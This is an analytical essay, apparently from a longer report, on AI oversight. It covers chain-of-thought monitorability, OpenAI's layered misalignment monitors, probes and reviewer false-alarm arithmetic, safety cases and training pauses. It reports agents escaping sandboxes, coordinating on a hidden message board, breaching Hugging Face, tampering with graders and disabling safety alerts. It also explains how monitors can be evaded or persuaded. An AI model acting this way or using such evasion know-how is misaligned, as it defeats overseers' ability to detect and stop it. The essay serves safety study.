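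A developer that keeps its architecture readable may also have to train the model to write more informative reasoning. In a December 2026 post, Anwar and colleagues report that rewarding informative reasoning helped monitors predict unsafe responses, even from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. If that holds for frontier models, developers could offset some of the loss that OpenAI expects from scaling. Such training would not help with a latent chain of thought, which produces no text to improve.

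Some would rather put the effort into reading models' internals. If better pretraining reduces models' need to reason in text, whatever their architecture, spending money on readable designs only delays the loss of readable reasoning. A method that could read vectors directly would work on both looped and latent models. But such methods aren't ready. Understanding AI writes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says such methods do not yet match chain-of-thought monitoring.

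Research on interpreting latent reasoning also needs time above all, and readable reasoning helps it progress. A researcher who builds a tool for reading vectors can test it on a model that writes its reasoning down and see whether the tool finds the same plan to cheat that appears in the text. On a model with a latent chain of thought, the researcher would have little to check the tool against. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures now, in case the effort to preserve the present ones fails. Developers should fund that work, but they shouldn't adopt an opaque design in the hope that somebody will learn to read it later.

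## Monitoring systems inside AI companies

Readable reasoning helps only if a person or a program reads it in time to act. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It left out the safeguards that protect its public products to measure everything the models could do. In its incident report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and ExploitGym's creators say some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They left notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 8 July they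 used the same server to reach the public internet.

Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and found login credentials that its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers (processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release, did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

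OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their 91-page analysis focuses on the secret message board the agents used to carry out the attack. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. Both could be right, since OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tampered with their outputs to convince the automated grader that they had not cheated. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

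### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

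The agents then used the package server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline. They blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's next useful alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

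Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems more instructive. On 27 June, the tool worked and the responders understood roughly what was happening, but network scans are normal in a hacking test, so this one was probably easy to explain away. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board.

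The agents' reasoning would have been harder to explain away, but nobody was reading it at the time. When OpenAI reviewed it later, it found that the models had been "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the graders. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. The company's chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on its employees' use of coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how that monitoring worked in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' actions and reasoning after each session had ended, when an attack might already be over, and sent suspicious cases to people.

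### From July to October

A developer that sets up monitoring has to decide which activity to cover, what evidence to read, how soon to read it, who responds, and what the responders can stop. OpenAI changed all five of these decisions after July.

| | July evaluations | System described in October |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | No misalignment monitors | Training, tests, internal use and some customer use |
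| Evidence | Alerts from networks and servers | Internal activity, reasoning, actions and network logs |
| Timing | After a security tool raised an alert | At the end of each turn for some work, moving to every 30 minutes or less |
| Responders | On-call staff | Security and training teams, at any hour for severe alerts |
| Power to stop | Staff could stop a test but advised against it | Responders can end runs, and some alerts pause work automatically |

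OpenAI monitors its more capable models more extensively, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet. It monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

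The word "most" matters because the research model behind the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and may well have belonged to that middle group. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, goes further and says that monitoring of frontier models now covers all internal deployments that use tools. This rule is better than one based on a model's abilities, because a model needs tools to break into anything, and a developer can check whether a model has tools more easily than estimate how dangerous it is.

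### Following one note through the layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the new system as four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. The checks that use the least compute come first and screen a lot of activity, and those that use more closely examine what remains. For example, the checks might screen a note like the one an OpenAI agent left on the package server in May: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

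The note first has to get past activation probes. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. To build a probe, researchers record the numbers that pass between the network's layers in runs where a model misbehaved and in runs where it did not, then search for weights that separate the two groups. In its simplest form, the probe is a weighted sum:

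score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1. A run with the numbers 0.9 and 0.3 scores 1.5, and a run with 0.2 and 0.8 scores −0.4. A threshold of 1 flags only the first run. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more honest work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible and accepts the false alarms.

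Probes add little computation because the model has to compute these numbers anyway. They might also flag a run whose chain of thought is empty or misleading, which makes them attractive for a model like Astra. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals, says in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it found "a clear internal signal" of reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and others would need to confirm it on the models they use. A probe gives only a score, so somebody still has to find out what the agent was doing.

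The greater weakness is that a probe is trained on examples and may miss misbehaviour unlike any of them. OpenAI is still evaluating how well its probes detect unfamiliar kinds, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to that layer without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes but doesn't explain further. Skipping the probes costs more, but it means that the next layer checks all of this traffic, including anything the probes would have missed.

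The next layer is an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. In the example, it might find a remark that another agent may have the missing file, followed by the command that saves the note. For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more text. Checking when the agent condenses its work is sensible because details are lost in the summary, and OpenAI found that some models had abused this step to tamper with their records. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work. That would allow about 26 checks in the 13 hours that the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

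If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines it. The investigator can look up the purpose of the test, read the available transcripts from the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. It would need to establish whether the monitored agent was allowed to ask others for help. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, so a message is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. Security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

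For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. This layer is the most likely to reveal agents using a message board, because the server's logs would show hundreds of them writing and reading notes, whereas one agent's transcript contains only a single odd note. Alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns.

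The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. In its August report, OpenAI said it expects people who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

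This rule is arguably the most important change because it makes stopping the default. On 27 June, the responders had to decide whether the situation seemed bad enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong to continue the test, and they had already found agents using a server in ways nobody had authorised. However, the rule applies only to alerts that the system classes as severe, so a misclassified alert could lead to the same outcome as in June.

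### One million runs

Because serious misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alerts are false. Suppose a developer runs agents one million times and 100 of the runs are harmful. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At 15 minutes per alert, an engineer would need about 2,500 hours to review them all, which is more than a year of full-time work. A second layer of monitoring can remove many of the false alerts.

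Now suppose that an AI reviewer reads only the flagged runs, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. The engineer can read them all in about 46 hours, and almost half of them are real. But the developer now misses about 14 harmful runs instead of 5, because a run reaches the engineer only if it is flagged and the reviewer then confirms it.

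These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's, which may not be true. If both treat the word "exploit" as suspicious, the reviewer will confirm many of the monitor's false alarms. The table shows what happens if it confirms 60% of them. It also shows an arrangement in which both layers read every run and either can raise an alert.

| Arrangement | Harmful runs caught, of 100 | False alerts |
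|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer checks the monitor's alerts, independent mistakes | about 86 | about 100 |
| Reviewer checks the monitor's alerts, shared mistakes | about 86 | about 6,000 |
| Either can raise an alert, independent mistakes | 99 or 100 | about 19,900 |

Independence matters just as much for catching harmful runs. In the last arrangement, the monitor misses 5% of them and the reviewer misses 10%, so together they miss only 0.5% if their mistakes are independent. But if both judge by the chain of thought, an agent that leaves its plan out of the text may get past both, and the reviewer adds very little.

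OpenAI's layers are partly independent because they use different evidence. A probe measures internal activity, the reviewer reads text, and the later investigation adds logs that the agent did not write. But the reviewer and the investigators are AI models, and if they come from the same family as the agent, they may accept the same excuses. OpenAI's incident report concludes that developers need overlapping and independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

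The 5% sample is poorly suited to catching individual cases, but it can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor misses. In the example, the monitor leaves about 990,000 runs unflagged, so the sample contains about 49,500 of them. On average, it includes only 0.25 of the 5 harmful runs that the monitor missed, and the reviewer would raise nearly 500 false alerts while reading it. But if a new kind of misbehaviour appeared in 1,000 runs and the probes missed every case, the sample would contain about 50 of them, which is plenty to show that the probes don't detect it.

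### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company says the warning would have given responders time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services".

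That last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline from August. According to the timeline, agents reached a public website just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, and on the morning of 9 July they ran code inside a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. The first leak from Hugging Face's servers came almost two days later. The 30 hours may therefore start from a later escape than the first. The alert would still have come in time to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps not Modal's customer.

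Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. A replay also tests a monitor on a case its designers have studied closely. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its ability to find this type of behaviour when it reviewed old training runs, and the same hindsight may have shaped the monitors. A new attack might look different. A replay cannot show how people would have responded, and in June the people who received a correct alert let the test continue. The same limitations apply to OpenAI's separate estimate that its production safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

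An incident in September is therefore better evidence. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. It exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, as Business Today reports. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 11 days after the agents' return to the internet. The company paused frontier reinforcement learning after the September escape.

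This was a live case that nobody had prepared for, and both the monitors and the responders acted quickly. But the escape resembled the one in July, and OpenAI had spent the weeks in between improving its detection of that kind of escape. The monitors also did nothing to prevent the escape, so the model had internet access for at least some of those minutes. A faster agent, or one that needed only to send a single file, could have finished in that time.

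OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a new model will behave. Outside testers should also try to defeat these monitoring systems, because a company that designs both the monitor and the test may overlook the same thing in both.

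### Agents that persuade or disable a monitor

An AI reviewer can read a full account of misbehaviour and still accept the agent's excuse for it. Davies and Bearman worry about biased rationalisations, and Astra tends to describe workarounds as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI's reviewer may be especially prone to this problem because it reads the agent's actions with the same context that the agent had. That context helps it understand why the agent acted, but also includes everything that led the agent astray. In July, messages from other agents drew models away from their assigned tasks. A reviewer built on a similar model would read the same messages and might find them just as persuasive.

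An agent's reasoning could persuade a reviewer that a bad action was reasonable. Developers can reduce this risk by showing one reviewer only the agent's actions and the limits of its task. If an agent in a coding test logged in with a stranger's password, this reviewer would see the login but not the agent's justification for it. The reviewer would miss problems that only the reasoning reveals, such as deliberately poor work, so developers should also use a second reviewer that sees the full context, including the reasoning. If the two disagree, developers would have good reason to send the case to an investigator.

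An agent with enough access can also interfere with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts from a system meant to flag misbehaviour. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". OpenAI was assessing whether its models have a broader tendency to avoid monitoring.

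At least one such case may have been a misunderstanding rather than an attempt to hide. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well, and disabled the security alerts. Whether the cause is misunderstanding or concealment, the remedy is to keep the monitor's settings and logs on systems that the agents have no permission to change. In the July incident, by contrast, OpenAI found no case in which the agents' attempts to manipulate their records had altered what its graders or monitors saw.

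### Keeping alerts out of the reward

A model that loses reward when a monitor flags it during training may learn to hide the flagged behavior, as happened in experiments by Baker and colleagues. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training.

This protects the monitor, but training can then keep rewarding behaviour that OpenAI knows to be bad, which is a serious drawback. In one of the training runs behind the July model, agents earned rewards for probing their surroundings in forbidden ways, and this probing became more frequent as training continued. It is better to fix the task that rewards cheating, though Korbak and colleagues warned that repeated fixes can leave only the cheating that the monitor misses.

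OpenAI also uses flags to decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. A pause does not change the reward for any particular attempt, so it puts much less pressure on the model to hide. However, the August report announces wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour in training. These comply with the rule on flags only if they judge actions without seeing the reasoning or the monitors' verdicts. An outside assessor could usefully check this, given how often graders have seen reasoning by accident.

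### Paying for the readers

Reading everything with a capable model is expensive. In the example of one million runs, suppose an AI reviewer costs a tenth as much as the run it reads. Reviewing every run would add 10% to the developer's bill. If probes screen the runs first, the reviewer reads only the 10,094 flagged runs and the sample of about 49,500, which adds about 0.6%. However, a harmful run that the probes miss then has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. OpenAI sends its frontier training and internal coding traffic straight to the reviewer, which suggests that it considers the higher cost worthwhile there.

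Monitoring can also cause delays if an AI system has to wait for each check. OpenAI monitors training asynchronously, meaning that training continues while the monitors work. This keeps training fast, but a harmful action can take effect before anyone has read about it. In Codex, OpenAI offers a stricter option called auto-review, in which another model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. If the action looks risky, the system blocks it or asks the user. Such delays would add up over millions of training steps, so it makes sense to reserve these checks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as using a new password or opening an outside connection.

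Neither kind of monitoring helps much if the alerts come from too narrow a range of work. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may appear only after long observation, and that findings from its own researchers' use may not carry over to other settings. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish the share of harmful behaviour that evades their monitors. This figure would be more informative than a list of incidents the monitors caught, but a developer can calculate it only from cases where it knows whether the behaviour was harmful, and those are mostly tests.

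### Other people's conversations

Monitoring customers raises privacy questions that do not arise when a company monitors its own tests. People give AI agents medical records, business plans and private letters, and few would want a stranger to read them because a probe tuned to tolerate false alarms had flagged them by mistake. OpenAI has adapted the system for some customers who use its most capable models, but it does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

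Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the one at risk. A company has every reason to stop an agent that is about to delete its database. Alerts are less effective when an agent harms somebody else. If a customer's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the alert would have gone to the customer, who might have been asleep or might have wanted the attack to continue. OpenAI separately uses classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, which should prevent some of these cases. For the rest, a reasonable compromise would be to let human reviewers see a conversation only when several monitoring layers flag an attack on an outside system, and to show them only the parts they need to confirm it.

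## Safety cases and conditions for stopping

Monitors check for problems in a model that is already running. A developer can also require a justification, usually a safety case, before it starts a training run, lets its staff use a model or releases the model, and not proceed without one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

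*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI companies, and argues that they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts design, training and the addition of safeguards as development, so a company may need to give this explanation long before release.

### The parts of a case

A safety case has a claim, a context, evidence and an argument. For the coding agent that fudged a test, the developer might claim that no fudged test will get into the finished product. The context is the setting in which the claim holds, for instance one software project where the agent has no internet access. As evidence, the developer might report that engineers planted 200 fudged tests and the monitor flagged 190 of them. In the argument, the developer explains why this evidence supports the claim. The reasons might be that the agent can't change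 a test without editing a test file, that the system holds every such edit until the monitor has read it, and that the planted tests resemble those the agent would fudge.

A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for supporting the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. A test that finds no such ability supports that claim only if somebody also explains why the test would have revealed the ability if the system had it.

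Julian Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes four kinds of safety argument, from the easiest to make to the hardest. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't cause a catastrophe; in a control case, that it could but something would stop it; and in a trustworthiness case, that it could but reliably won't. In a deference case, the developer relies on another AI system's judgement that the model is safe, so must show that the other system is competent and trustworthy.

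Schulz wrote in October 2025 that developers had mostly argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could hardly argue that its models were unable to attack a real network.

### A case with two premises

Schulz's own proposal combines two of these arguments. The first premise is that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. The second is that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that could lead to one. His example is a model that copies itself off the developer's servers. If the model can't plan the escape without writing the plan down, and the monitor flags any such plan, the developer can stop it.

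This safety case doesn't require the model's stated reasoning to be completely faithful, provided the model can't do the dangerous reasoning unnoticed. But each case covers only one danger, and any route to disaster that doesn't depend on readable reasoning needs a separate case.

To test the first premise, a developer runs its usual tests for dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. The tests will overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it reasons in its answer. They will underestimate this ability if the model deliberately underperforms, or if the testers overlook ways to bring out its full ability. For example, some models do better when they can write meaningless filler, because the extra tokens allow more computation. An underestimate is worse, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

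To test the second premise, testers prompt and then train the model to evade the monitor, much as in Redwood Research's stress tests. They also tell the model how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide a plan and give it a private space to prepare. Schulz cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which enough training against the monitor let models evade it completely.

A developer therefore has to decide how much help with evading the monitor a model could realistically get. Schulz argues that a safety case that relies on monitoring during wide use fails if any prompt lets the model evade the monitor. A widely used model will probably come across descriptions of evasion techniques, including the research papers about them. If evasion appears only after training, the developer would have to show that its own training put less pressure on the model than the test did, and nobody yet has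 a rigorous way to compare the two.

### When the model needs less writing

An invented example shows how this safety case changes as models get better at reasoning without text. A harmful task would take a skilled person six hours. A model's odds of completing it without written reasoning are its no-CoT time horizon divided by the length of the task. A horizon of 36 minutes therefore gives odds of 1 to 10. With written reasoning, each model would succeed 80% of the time, and the monitor misses 5% of written attempts, so a written attempt succeeds unnoticed 4% of the time.

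| Model | No-CoT time horizon | Succeeds without writing | Succeeds in writing, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 minutes | 1% | 4% |
| Second | 36 minutes | 9% | 4% |
| Third | 6 hours | 50% | 4% |

A better monitor would make the first model safer, because the monitor is its weak point. The second model is already more likely to succeed without writing out its reasoning than with it, and even a perfect monitor of the chain of thought would not reduce the 9% chance that an unwritten attempt succeeds. The first premise has failed for this model even though its horizon is only a tenth of the task's length. The first two horizons are close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on mathematics problems, but those estimates may not carry over to dangerous tasks.

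The second premise is likely to fail next. A model that doesn't need its chain of thought for a task can fill it with anything, as Astra did when it wrote about a desk and a mug while answering an unrelated question.

The developer can try to replace the first premise with evidence about the safeguards around the model. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions catches 70% of the third model's attempts, and the sandbox blocks 90%. If the two fail independently, both fail in 3% of attempts, so the model gets through about 1.5% of the time. But if every attempt that defeats the sandbox also evades the monitor, both fail in 10% of attempts, and the model gets through 5% of the time. The developer therefore needs tests that attack both safeguards at once.

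The new argument also covers fewer situations. It might hold for training in a sealed environment, but it no longer applies once employees give the model access to the internet and the company's code. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important in deployment. A developer that deploys a model this way is moving from a control case towards a trustworthiness case, which is harder to make.

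According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's computer-use tests fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. The drop is good evidence that Astra behaved better in the test. But because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, OpenAI is less able to check why it behaved well and whether it would do so elsewhere.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

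OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

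The documentation has to address alignment, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is supposed to make misbehaviour less likely. AI agents and people review the training data and fix any tasks that reward cheating. Graders penalise models that exploit the testing environment, but the graders can't see the models' chain of thought. The developer also tracks whether models recognise that they are in a test, and sets the level of test awareness that blocks the run.

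Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. Developers use saved versions of the model, taken during training, to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet. They keep records of the agents' activity in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them.

Monitoring has to catch what gets past the other two. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This protects against an alert going unattended at night, but staff can acknowledge an alert without resolving the problem. The rule alone would not have stopped the agents in June, because OpenAI's on-call staff did answer the alert. The August rule, which makes pausing the default, might have stopped them.

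The proposal also sets out who decides:

- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The people running the training have to respond.
- A group of senior leaders then reviews the case. It includes the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
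- The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.
- If a new finding, such as a software flaw, may invalidate the case, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

Individual vetoes are good because a majority eager to continue can't outvote the one person who sees the problem. OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases, and in November it said that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) doubts whether the proposal would be enough but says full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

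### How the pauses ended

OpenAI stopped some work before it had a formal procedure for doing so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The August pause therefore followed at least partly from a threshold the company had published 16 months earlier.

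OpenAI ended the two-week pause after strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, to gather evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, it started that run on 28 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured environments first. This was sensible, because a pause that also stops safety research delays the evidence needed to end the pause.

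OpenAI says these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

They also did not prevent the escape of 20 September, about three weeks after the large run started. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

The evidence for that restart came mainly from teams of AI agents that tried to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents found ways to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across tasks that were supposed to be separate. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI then fixed the flaws the agents had found and tightened its network restrictions.

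According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company concluded that agents could not "trivially exploit" any way of getting online without its monitors noticing. This is useful, but "trivially" leaves open routes that an agent could find with more effort, and the agents in July were very persistent. The finding is also about containment and monitoring, and doesn't show that the models had become less inclined to escape.

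OpenAI published this evidence three weeks after training resumed, so outsiders had little chance to check it beforehand. A separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

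OpenAI can now stop work faster. It says a system called Control Room halts further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. A quick and reliable switch makes it easier to stop on weak evidence, because a mistaken stop is less disruptive if the work can soon resume.

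### A shelved release and a withdrawn pledge

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users and exceeded its authorisation in tests. This decision was separate from the September pause in training, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi.

This was a real condition for stopping, and a finished product failed to meet it. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons both favored holding the model back, since a model that deceives its users is a poor product. Holding back a model that is excellent at its job but impossible to monitor would be a harder test of the company's rules, because that model might sell very well. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better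 than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so holding back a model because of its conduct did not restore monitorability.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that this decision was independent of any security incident.

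Early safety policies set conditions under which a developer would halt development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But in February 2026, six months before those environments went quiet, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

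The argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The argument against it is that the promise now lapses when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic's pauses in August suggest that a company may stop without having promised to, but they were short, and outsiders could not have relied on them. A promise would matter most if stopping for months would make the company lose its competitive position, and no developer has faced that choice yet.

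### Who argues and who judges

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object to the way AI companies use them. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. AI developers tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. The result can be "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made.

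OpenAI's proposal partly answers this objection, since it requires an argument before and during training instead of only at release. But the requirement starts with reinforcement learning, after the company has chosen the architecture and finished pre-training. OpenAI's own research in November found that both affect how much a model can do without written reasoning. So by the time anyone writes the safety case, the developer may already have weakened the premise it most depends on. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider the risks of a new architecture before building it, and warn against dividing one system into separate cases for each stage. A developer could meet this criticism by starting the safety case when choosing a design and revising it at each later step.

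According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is reasonable, because a team that has to argue for safety will look for reasons to believe in it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The dissent report would also help, provided its author has enough time and access to find real faults.

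It also depends on whether employees feel free to disagree. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information, and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, a junior employee who has to write a dissent report may now be more cautious.

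The people with vetoes all work for the company whose run they could stop. In Britain's nuclear industry, the operator also writes its own safety case, but a regulator decides whether it is good enough. OpenAI proposes to give auditors enough access to check its cases, and it has hired outside assessors to complement them. The safety research group Apollo Research, for example, will assess four claims, listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is close to Schulz's second premise, and it may be the hardest to defend for Astra.

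Even an honest judge may have little evidence. If 3,000 independent test runs contain no sabotage, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). That would still allow up to 1,000 acts of sabotage in a million runs. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is uncertain when it can recognise a test. More testing therefore can't make up for weak monitoring, and a safety case that rests on good behaviour alone should justify only limited access.

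### Thresholds that move

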